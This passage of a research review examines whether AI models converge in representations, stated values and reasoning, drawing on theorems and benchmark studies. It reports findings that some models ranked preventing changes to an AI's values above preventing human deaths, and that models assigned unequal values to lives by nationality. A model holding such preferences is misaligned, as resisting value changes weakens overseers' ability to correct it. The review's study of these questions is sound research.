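In the three-event world, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A one-dimensional encoder can put animals at +1 and lorries at −1, with a loss of 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, or it can put dogs at +√2, wolves at −√2 and lorries at 0, with a loss of 1.5. The first loss is lower, so perfectly trained one-dimensional encoders for photographs and words will both separate animals from lorries, and they can differ only in which group is positive and which is negative.

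If the two modalities have different positive pairs, their representations agree only approximately. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the remaining distance between the representations is at most proportional to the difference between the two matrices, divided by the spectral gap. When the gap is small, a small difference in pairs can cause a large difference in representations.

### A gap in the headline claim

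Balestriero and LeCun summarise the condition as requiring each positive pair to be two observations of one scene. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, shows that this summary can't be taken literally. If every positive pair shows exactly the same state (dog with dog, wolf with wolf, lorry with lorry), every eigenvalue is 1 and both of the one-dimensional encoders above have zero loss. The image network may then learn to separate animals from lorries while the text network learns to separate dogs from wolves. These two encoders are uncorrelated, which is as different as whitened encoders can be. Li proves that such pairs allow uncorrelated encoders with zero loss whenever the world has more than 2k states.

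The theorem still holds, because its formal statement allows pairs of different but related states. In the three-event world, the occasional dog–wolf or dog–lorry pair gave the representation its shape. But "one scene" then has to cover several states, and something has to determine which states belong together. Two training methods that group states differently can have different limits.

The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. A caption doesn't determine everything in a picture, and their networks replace whitening with a softer substitute, for which uniqueness is assumed rather than proved. Li cites counterexamples by Xu for one such substitute, in which every optimal encoder keeps irrelevant detail.

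### Why next-word prediction does worse

Every caption carries information about the scene and about its own wording. Balestriero and LeCun use the term "good views" for pairs that share only the scene, such as two people's captions of the same picture. Two copies of one caption with different words hidden are bad views, because they share the wording as well. If hiding words preserves the wording better than the kth distinction between scenes, an encoder with k dimensions uses some of them for wording, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in an image network. The squared error after the best rotation is at least 2k(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the encoder's representation that the scene explains.

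Next-word prediction has a similar structure. For a context c, the next word y and word vectors w, its loss is

−⟨h(c), w_y⟩ + log Σᵥ exp⟨h(c), wᵥ⟩

The first term pulls the context towards the next word, and the second stops it from moving towards all words. Each positive pair is a passage and its continuation, which share the author's vocabulary and style as well as the subject, so a language model should learn a good deal about style that has no counterpart in pictures. Balestriero and LeCun treat this as a prediction to test, because their theorem about bad views covers a single encoder, while next-word prediction has separate vectors for contexts and words.

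To test this, they trained text encoders of the same size on the same captions and changed only the objective. On captions of Flickr photographs, the scene explained 80% of the good-view representation in its 32 strongest directions, compared with 66% for bad views and 61% for next-word prediction. Neighbour overlap with DINOv2 was 0.232 for good views, 0.132 for bad views and 0.122 for next-word prediction. Giving the next-word model two captions of the same picture at a time raised its overlap only to 0.132, so pairing captions is not enough without an objective that uses the pairing.

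The larger experiment used texts attached to as many as 940 million web images and the 1,024 Wikipedia items from the 2024 study.

| Text model | Parameters | Training samples | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, good views | 109 million | 21.6 million | 0.109 |
| JEPA, good views | 109 million | 900 million | 0.184 |
| JEPA, bad views | 109 million | 900 million | 0.088 |
| Next-word prediction | 109 million | 900 million | 0.111 |
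| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | | 0.154 |

The good-view model needed about 1/42 as many samples as the next-word model to reach the same overlap. Each of its samples contained three texts, so it needed about 1/14 as much text. The team scored only the next-word model's final checkpoint, so that model may have reached 0.109 earlier in its run. The 0.184 is an average over three training runs. A fourth run, with a different setting, reached only 0.121. The average of all four, 0.168, is still higher than the score of any language model tested.

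A bigger qualification is that two of the three texts for each image came from an automatic captioner that used CLIP to process the image, so the training data contained descriptions based on a vision model. Replacing those captions with paraphrases of the image's original web text lowered the overlap of a smaller model from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison with Llama and Qwen is uneven because those models learned from general text, while the JEPA learned from descriptions of pictures. The comparison between objectives is fairer, since all three small models were trained on the same texts, although the team tuned its settings only for the good-view model.

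These results are good evidence that the choice of positive pairs strongly affects similarity. A video experiment also supports this. DINOv2, which learned from different crops of single pictures, agreed more with a new image model trained on crops than with one trained on different frames of the same clip (0.144 against 0.132). Crops are bad views according to the theory, but they are the kind DINOv2 was trained on. The results also weaken one reading of the 2024 trend. A model with 109 million parameters can resemble a vision model more than a model with 72 billion does, so high similarity to vision models is not a reliable sign of general ability.

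### When equal predictions imply equal representations

A different group of theorems starts from a network's predictions instead of its training pairs. A statistical model is identifiable if its predictions determine its internals. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a weak form of this for many classifiers and language models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. In all of them, the probability of a label or word y given an input x depends on an inner product between a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for the label:

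p(y | x) = exp⟨f(x), g(y)⟩ / Σ exp⟨f(x), g(y′)⟩

Divide the probability of y by that of a fixed reference label y₀ and take the logarithm. The sum in the denominator cancels, leaving

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = ⟨f(x), g(y) − g(y₀)⟩

If two networks always give the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both, and so is the right side. Each additional label gives another equation. If f(x) has M coordinates and there are M suitably varied labels besides y₀, the equations can be solved for one network's f(x) in terms of the other's, and the solution is an invertible linear map. Language models easily have enough labels. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 word pieces, and its vectors have at most a few thousand coordinates.

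The theorem shows that representations are unique only up to an invertible linear map (the third row of the first table), so distances and nearest neighbours can still differ. It also covers only the vectors from which a network computes its output, not those in earlier layers. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that next-word prediction, too, fixes the representation of a context at best up to an invertible linear map.

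Plato's Key transferred facts between language models by rotating vectors, and a rotation usually worked at least as well as a more flexible linear map. The vectors came from middle layers, so this result is not directly comparable with the identifiability result. But the models agreed more closely than identifiability alone would require, so something besides their predictions must have caused the closer agreement.

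The theorem also needs the predictions to be exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved with their rearranged classifiers that nearly equal predictions are not enough, and a small example shows where the argument fails. Suppose two classifiers both give a picture of a dog a 99.9% probability of being a dog. The first gives wolf 0.09% and lorry 0.01%, and the second does the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is only about 0.002, and the classifiers would score the same in any practical test. But the ratio of wolf to lorry is 9 in the first and 1/9 in the second. The proof of identifiability relies on these ratios, so the two networks may represent dogs quite differently.

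Nielsen and colleagues then found a stricter measure under which closeness does guarantee similar representations. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely labels count too. If two networks are within ε of each other on this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, allowing for linear maps. Ordinary training doesn't minimise this measure directly.

It is less clear how much this matters for language models. The result about almost perfect classifiers assumes that every input has one correct label. That assumption fits photographs of single objects better than text, where many words could reasonably come next and a good model has to get all their probabilities roughly right.

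### What the random start can fix for good

Shi and colleagues, whose ordering of similarity criteria helped clarify the dispute over measurement, also asked which criteria two separate training runs will meet. Their first result concerns a linear autoencoder, a network that turns an input x into a representation Ex and reconstructs the input as WEx. In the smallest case, the input is one number, which the network multiplies first by e and then by w. The reconstruction is perfect whenever w × e = 1, so both e = 1 with w = 1 and e = 2 with w = ½ are solutions.

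Training in very small steps changes e in proportion to w, and w in proportion to e, so e² − w² never changes. A network that starts at e = w = 0.5 ends at e = w = 1. One that starts at e = 1.25 and w = 0.25 has e² − w² = 1.5, and ends at e ≈ 1.41 and w ≈ 0.71. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, so training on more data changes neither. When the representation is a single number, the two networks differ only in scale. With two numbers, one run may stretch the first coordinate and another the second, so the relative distances differ as well.

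Shi and colleagues proved the general version. Two runs with independent random starts have a CKA below 1 with probability 1, and the chance that their CKA comes close to 1 has a limit that doesn't depend on the amount of data. The two representations do keep the same directions of the data. In simulations, none of 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs in the limit of infinite data, met the team's criteria for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA.

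Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the problem. Among all solutions with we = 1, the sum e² + w² is smallest at e = w = 1, so every run converges to the same solution. This is a proven case of the simplicity argument for convergence. With this penalty, runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. Starting from very small weights had a similar effect in the simulations.

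In trained image networks, the random start mattered less than the theorem might suggest. Without weight decay, it made distances differ more between runs, and Shi and colleagues had predicted that pairs of networks would not reliably meet the criterion for neighbours. But with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs met it.

Ziyin and Chuang's earlier theorem, which shows that standard training leads linear networks to a shared representation, is compatible with this one because the two cover different kinds of training. Standard training takes steps of finite size and estimates each from a random sample of the data, so the quantity that preserves the random start is no longer constant. Ziyin and Chuang attribute convergence to this randomness. As Balestriero and LeCun note, their proof covers deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps that give ordinary networks most of their power.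 IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, therefore overstates the result in a summary that presents it as having turned the Platonic hypothesis into a theorem and applies it regardless of architecture.

### Two objectives that agree only on order

The second result from Shi and colleagues compares two contrastive objectives. InfoNCE leads to the limit that Huh and colleagues derived, where inner products equal the PMI plus a constant. With the spectral contrastive loss, the inner products instead equal the ratio P(a, b)/(P(a) · P(b)), without the logarithm.

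In the three-event world, the spectral learner's inner products are 2 for dog with dog, 1 for dog with wolf, 0.5 for dog with lorry and 1.5 for lorry with lorry. The squared distances are then 2 between dog and wolf and 2.5 between dog and lorry. For InfoNCE they were 2 and 3.58. Both learners place the dog closer to the wolf than to the lorry, but the difference is larger for InfoNCE.

Shi and colleagues proved this for a family of finite worlds in which the probability of a pair depends exponentially on how similar its members are. If D is the squared distance in the first learner's limit, the second learner's is

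2(1 − exp(−D/2t))

where t sets how sharply the probability falls as similarity decreases. The function always increases, so with enough data the learners agree on the order of all distances and therefore on all nearest neighbours. But it flattens out at large distances, so their CKA stays below 1 for good.

Here each objective has its own unique limit, and the limits differ. This result belongs in the second row of the table. It counts against the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis, even under ideal conditions with unlimited data. It also suggests a possible mechanism for the Aristotelian hypothesis, as networks could share neighbours by learning the same relations on different scales.

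Real networks do not fit the mechanism well. In simulations that met the theorem's conditions, 94 of 96 pairs of models agreed on the order of all distances among eight inputs, but only after about 17 billion examples. When Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed even about which images were neighbours, by the team's criterion. Fitting the best increasing function, rather than just a change of scale and offset, reduced the remaining difference by only about 15%. The networks had apparently learned partly different relations, as image and language models also seem to do.

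### Concepts that carry over between agents

All of these theorems compare vectors. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell take a more general approach that doesn't depend on geometry. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variable must be a function of the other's.

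Suppose two photographs show the same animal. Agent B has a variable for whether the animal is a dog or a wolf, and either photograph alone is enough to determine its value. Wentworth and Lorell call this redundancy. Agent A has a variable that accounts for everything the photographs have in common, so once A knows its value, the first photograph provides no further information about the second. They call this mediation. If both properties hold, B's variable must be a function of A's.

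To see why, suppose that A's variable did not determine whether the animal was a dog or a wolf. Given its value, the photographs would be independent, so one would sometimes show a dog and the other a wolf. But both photographs always show the same animal, so A's variable must determine which it is, even if A has no separate concept of a wolf. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. If both agents have natural latents for the same observations, each latent is a function of the other, and the two differ only in how they label the possibilities. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions are slightly violated.

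This kind of agreement, in the last row of the table, guarantees that the agents can translate between their concepts, though the translation may be complicated and need not preserve distances. It also depends on redundancy, which is a strong condition. If captions use only the word "animal" for both dogs and wolves, the text does not distinguish them, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an image model's variable for the difference to have a counterpart in a language model. The theorem also concerns ideal agents whose predictions already agree, and whether trained networks contain natural latents is an empirical question.

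## Whether language models converge on the same stated values

Two agents can understand each other's concepts perfectly and still want opposite things, so convergence on values needs separate evidence. The best-known evidence for language models is in *Utility Engineering*, where Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that larger models have more similar preferences than smaller ones. They suggested that models' value judgments may converge with scale much as their representations do.

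### From choices to utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which state it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, because models can favour an option for its position. The 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, so they used an adaptive procedure to pick the most informative ones.

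A utility function assigns a number to every outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Models don't always choose consistently, so the researchers used a Thurstonian model, which treats each utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is 1, so the probability is Φ(0.8), or 79%. If both standard deviations were 2, the same difference in means would give only 61%. Fitting works in the opposite direction, by looking for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce the observed choices.

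Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 18 open and 5 proprietary models. These utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Utilities are easier to compare than representations because every model rates the same outcomes. The 17th number in every list is the rating of the same outcome, so no rotation is necessary. Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every two models' lists. Similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, including between models from different developers. They suggest that the main cause is overlapping data in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

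Some of this rise would occur even if the underlying preferences were no more alike, because noisy answers lower measured agreement, just as noisy recordings lower brain scores. If two models' utilities correlate at 0.8, the measured correlation is about 0.4 when each model's reliability is 0.5, and 0.76 when it is 0.95. Small models' choices fit a utility function less well, so noise probably lowers their similarity scores more. But noise can't explain why large models agree, since two models could each have consistent preferences and still rank the outcomes in opposite ways.

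### The same choice inside a different task

Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions without any surrounding task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The team tested five models on all pairs of 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money, animals saved and the model's own shutdown.

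Each model's broad ranking of outcomes barely changed between contexts. The rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. In the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, but the mean shift was only 2.5 places out of 50.

The high correlation comes partly from easy comparisons. Nearly all models prefer saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it, so a list that mixes these categories will produce high correlations however models rank the items within each category. Within the human life category, the correlation between Qwen's rankings in two contexts fell as low as 0.42. In the original result too, two models could have similar utilities overall and still disagree about the contentious cases.

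The most widely quoted numbers from *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. The researchers fitted a curve to each kind of good, in which the utility of N units is a · ln N + b. If two goods have the same slope a, then N₁ units of the first are worth as much as N₂ units of the second when

N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a)

This method estimates that GPT-4o's exchange rate is about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such rates depend exponentially on the difference between the two values of b, so a small change in that difference can change the rate a lot. With a = 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a rate of ten, and a difference of 1.6 gives a rate of five.

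Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates vary with context. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. They calculated rates differently, as the ratio of two utilities measured from a "no change" outcome set at zero. Such a ratio can change sharply when its denominator is close to zero, which may explain some of the most extreme cases, where rates varied more than thirtyfold. Measured against a large sum of money, the value of a human life still varied by a factor of 1.89. Some of the variation also matters for safety. When writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

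These shifts don't rule out convergence, because context may change different models' preferences in the same way. In a second experiment, the team asked the same five models to compare 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes". All five ranked countries of the Global South higher than their average when writing a video script, and lower than their average when given no task. But the models' baseline preferences differed, and a developer's home country did not predict which way its model leaned.

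### Near-perfect agreement on ten numbers

The highest reported agreement comes from Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. In one question, a separated parent learns that the father plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new partner without discussing it first. The four options include insisting on being consulted and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. Each option expresses a different value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes power, security and benevolence.

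Five American and five Chinese models answered the questions. The correlation between any two models was between 0.99 and 1.00. For pairs of human participants, it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

These correlations compare profiles of ten numbers, each showing how often a model chose one value, rather than 15,000 separate answers. Two models that each choose the benevolent option 40% of the time have the same score for benevolence, even if they choose it in different situations. The comparison with humans is also less striking than it looks, because random error alone would make people's profiles look less alike than models' profiles. Each person answered about 107 questions, and each value came up about 43 times, which gives a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points. For each model, each value came up 6,000 times, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points.

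Averaging over the 47 people removes most of that error, and the average human profile correlated with the models' at 0.99. So the models seem to agree on roughly what the average participant would choose. They may also agree because some options are better advice. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 had to write an action for every value in every situation, and an action based on pleasure or power will often be a poor answer to a family problem.

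Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire in which they rate how well short descriptions of people fit them. The models mostly agreed with one another, as they had in the dilemmas, with correlations above 0.85 for all pairs that didn't include Gemini. But the values a model declared in the questionnaire had an average correlation of only 0.32 with those it chose in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. Because these correlations are based on only ten values, neither can be clearly distinguished from zero.

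Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the close match with people in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and concluded that advanced models form a tight cluster outside the human range. The 12 models they list as closed-source were on average 0.98 from the human mean, while the average distance between humans was 0.53. Both results can be right, because correlation ignores magnitude. A model that rates every value twice as far from neutral as people do correlates perfectly with them but is still far away.

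The evidence that the models form a single cluster is weaker. Distances from the human mean ranged from 0.54 to 1.51 among those 12 models. Nine of them were closest to the same type of human respondent, but six of those nine were OpenAI models.

### Agents, and the question of which values

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how models act, rather than which written options they choose. It gave 14 models 4,335 tasks to carry out with software tools, each designed to bring two values into conflict. Another AI model scored the steps they took, using criteria that psychologists had checked. Care or loyalty ranked first among five moral values for 11 of the 14 models. The order of all five values was the same for two Claude models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.5, out of 120 possible orders.

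Clear exceptions were GPT-5.4 Mini, which put care last, and Grok 4.20, which put authority first. For another set of 14 everyday values, such as privacy, health and family loyalty, the average correlation between pairs of models' published rankings is about 0.74. This is substantial, but much lower than 0.99.

Dong and colleagues also changed the harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it access to tools. They overstate the effect when they report that this changed a model's values about as much as switching to another model family. They compare changes in individual values, 74% of which exceeded one point, with differences between models' averages over many values, which are smaller because high and low scores cancel. On each of the 14 everyday values, the models differed by at least 1.6 points, and on scientific understanding they differed by 4.5. Some harness effects were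 still large. Conformity rose from seventh to second place among Claude Sonnet 4.6's values when the model ran in a different harness.

If models were converging on one set of values, different tests should find roughly the same set. Two further studies allow that comparison. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) tests how models choose between the duties of two social roles. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), Chen, Choi and colleagues gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit and grouped the values behind each option into four broad categories.

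| Study | Test | Preferred values | Less preferred values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | questionnaire | self-direction, universalism, benevolence | power, achievement, tradition |
| *RoleConflictBench* | conflicts between social roles | benevolence, security, universalism | power, stimulation, hedonism |
| Dong and colleagues | tasks with software tools | security, self-direction, universalism | benevolence, conformity, hedonism |
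| Chen and colleagues | Reddit dilemmas | exploration and growth | benevolence and connection |

Universalism, which covers fairness and concern for all people and for nature, ranks high in all three tests based on Schwartz's list. Benevolence ranks near the top in two and near the bottom in the third. Zhang and colleagues found that stimulation ranked highest for most GPT models, but it is almost absent in *RoleConflictBench*. Models given the same test tend to agree, but much of what they agree on depends on the test.

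### Models that write their own instructions

A test with no fixed options avoids part of this problem. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models each write and repeatedly revise their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation. The models had no goal in some runs, were asked for a happier version of themselves in others, and were asked for a better version in the rest. Each model completed nine runs, for a total of 54.

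Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. Helpfulness fell just short of this standard. None of the models adopted deception or power as a value. Beyond these shared values, Claude Opus 4.5 stressed uncertainty about its own knowledge, Grok-4 stressed playfulness, and GPT-4o stressed care and collaboration. The models also differed in how they acted on the same request, especially in when they stopped revising.

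Stroganov measured the overlap between two final prompts as the number of kinds of value they shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. If two prompts each name six kinds and share four, the overlap is 4/8, or 0.5. Average overlap was 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between different models. Knowing which model wrote a prompt therefore helps only a little in predicting its values, as one would expect if the models share most of their vocabulary of values.

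Developers also ask assistants to be honest and clear, so the models may have been describing that role. The wording may also matter little in practice. GPT-4o kept revising its prompts for up to 101 rounds, but when Stroganov compared answers written under 20 successive pairs of them, a judge could not reliably tell which was better in any comparison.

### Preferences that do not motivate

A model's ranking of outcomes matters more if the model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities by the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, and these predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94%. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as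 a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other.

Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

| What differed between the two prompts | Entry compared | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or low | high-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
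| An added appeal to make an effort | with the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "world-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges noticed the difference. The fourth also shows that models respond to what the sponsor will fund, at least when the sponsor would fund something that developers have probably trained them to avoid.

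This is good evidence that a stated ranking does not work like a human desire for a reward. However, developers train assistants to do good work whatever the topic, and that training could hide any extra motivation. The rankings still predict some behaviour. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models in *Utility Engineering* named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Convergence in utilities is therefore better evidence of what models will recommend than of what they will pursue.

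### Text, training or capability

Three causes could make models agree. They all learn from human text. Developers then put them through similar post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Or capability itself may draw models towards certain values, for instance because better reasoning leads to them. The last possibility would count against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Larger models usually have more text and more careful post-training as well, so the trend with scale in *Utility Engineering* fits all three. They make different predictions in other experiments:

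| If the cause is | Before post-training, models should | One model given opposite post-training should | With text and post-training fixed, larger models should |
|---|---|---|---|
| common text | already agree | keep much the same values | agree more only as far as they learn the text better |
| similar post-training | agree less | end up with opposite values | agree no more than small ones |
| capability | agree if they are capable enough | resist more as it gets larger | agree more |

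Training on text probably pushes models toward the same values less strongly than toward the same representations. A model that gets the capital of France wrong will predict text badly, so training corrects the error. Training doesn't correct preferences in this way, because people disagree and a model has to imitate all of them to predict text well. Pre-training should therefore teach a model about many people's values, some more common than others. The values it expresses as its own could then depend on the context and on later training, which fits the shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found.

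In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of the second prediction. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers, and built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models (models that had only been pre-trained) from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families.

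The same Llama model's answers could align almost entirely with either party, depending on the training set. Among the answers that matched one party's majority, the share matching the Democrats' ranged from 0% to 99%. In all three models, a moderate majority in the training data became a larger one in the answers. Answers to questions that the training had not covered moved in the same direction, though less far. How much the majority grew depended more on the training methods than on the base model.

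This shows that post-training can determine a model's stated opinions on contested questions, at least in models of about eight billion parameters. The researchers kept only questions that divide the groups, so the result provides little evidence about preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as saving a life over receiving money. Training on shared text is still a plausible explanation for those preferences.

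Comparisons of models before and after post-training also suggest that it is important, but its effects differ between models. In *RoleConflictBench*, the base version of OLMo2 had a value profile unlike that of any other model, and instruction tuning brought it closer to the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning made each model's answers more consistent but moved different families in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that tuning made Llama and, to a smaller extent, Qwen more willing to put a person's preferences above cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral less willing. If developers' methods cause models to agree, the cause must be something those methods share, such as rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

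Pre-training also has lasting effects. Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score answers during post-training and so help shape other models. Those built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and control, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or warmth towards others. The difference persisted when both had the same preference data and fine-tuning. This supports the idea that values come partly from pre-training, but counts against the simple version, that overlapping text gives every model the same values. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that the similarity in models' writing is already latent in base models and that instruction tuning amplifies it. That result concerns style and content, though, and models that write alike can still rank outcomes differently.

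Some agreement between model families may also come from copying, since developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Liu and colleagues used their trained Llama models as teachers for smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The teachers' preferences passed to the students even though the training examples contained no explicit questions of opinion. Preferences hidden in lists of numbers mostly failed to pass between families, perhaps because ordinary answers contain more meaningful clues.

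There is no comparable evidence that greater capability makes models' values converge. Of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, the smallest changed its preferences least between contexts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed them most, which doesn't look like progress towards one fixed ranking. But the models differed in too many other ways for this to be conclusive. A better test would repeat the experiment that used opposite training sets, this time on several sizes of one base model, all pre-trained on the same text. If capability makes values converge, the gap between the two versions of each model should shrink as model size increases, especially on questions that those training sets did not cover.

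## Whether models converge in reasoning and choice

Two models can hold the same information about a problem and still apply different rules to it. A test made up of ordinary questions may not reveal the difference, because different rules often give the same answers to them.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random start of a small final classifier and the random grouping of the training examples. On ordinary test questions, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

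The researchers then tested sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across copies, so at least one copy wrongly judged that every swapped sentence followed from the original.

The copies had learned different rules. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that did fairly well on a related set of trick questions used grammar, while the rest treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. The ordinary test barely distinguished the two rules. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different solutions, and that a network with weak built-in biases does not favor any one of them. If so, the bias toward simple solutions, one proposed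 cause of convergence, was too weak here to select one rule. However, BERT is small by current standards, and the training covered a single task.

### More alike on the problems they fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang looked for the same kind of gap in newer models. They gave 14 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the same 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and everyday scenes (HellaSwag). For each problem, they recorded every layer's vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer. They then computed CKA for all 91 pairs of models. They called a problem hard if at most four models solved it and easy if at least ten did.

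The models' representations were more similar on hard problems, where CKA averaged 0.897, than on easy ones, where it averaged 0.830. Neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters hardly changed the difference in CKA. We would expect the opposite result if models became alike by representing reality correctly, because they should then agree most on the problems they solve.

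They trace this to attention, which models spread more evenly over the prompt on hard problems. This may reduce the differences in how models select information. The evidence is a correlation of about −0.43 between the spread of attention and the number of models that solved a problem, which doesn't establish that attention is the cause.

The pattern also depends on the subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday scenes. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest, after the fact, that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. However, the small networks that learned to add on a clock face show that even addition allows more than one method.

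"Hard" may not always mean that reasoning failed, either. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 55.0% and the one with 14 billion scored 51.0%, probably because some models lost marks for the form of their answers. In the pooled comparison, if the hard and easy groups contain different mixes of the four benchmarks, their CKA can differ for that reason alone, because any competent model can distinguish a math problem from a story. The results within each benchmark avoid this problem, and only two of the four clearly support the claim.

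Usama and Chang also found that models' representations are less similar in later layers. They trained a simple classifier on each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and split the model at the first layer where the classifier did better than chance. Average CKA was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways and then diverge in working out the answer.

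This result would be the most important in the paper if it were reliable, but another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Late layers also prepare the next token, and each model family splits text into tokens differently. Two models could therefore reach the same conclusion by the same steps and still have different representations near the output.

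A third test measured whether models use the representations they share. A classifier trained on one model's vectors to predict that model's success also predicted another model's success with 66% accuracy, only three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from a model's vectors changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers. The small effect is not very surprising, because a signal that a problem is difficult can predict failure without being part of the method for solving it.

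### Why untrained networks look alike

Usama and Chang found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones. Pairs of untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained versions. They infer that training makes models diverge from a common starting point, and that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their shared design.

Known biases of CKA could explain part of the difference. The CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of directions the vectors spread over, and training may reduce that number. The vectors of trained language models also tend to have a few very large entries. Huh and colleagues capped these entries, but Usama and Chang do not describe doing so.

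These biases cannot account for the whole result, because neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592) than with it (0.435). With five neighbours among 800 problems, chance would give only about 0.006 in both cases, so the untrained networks must have something in common.

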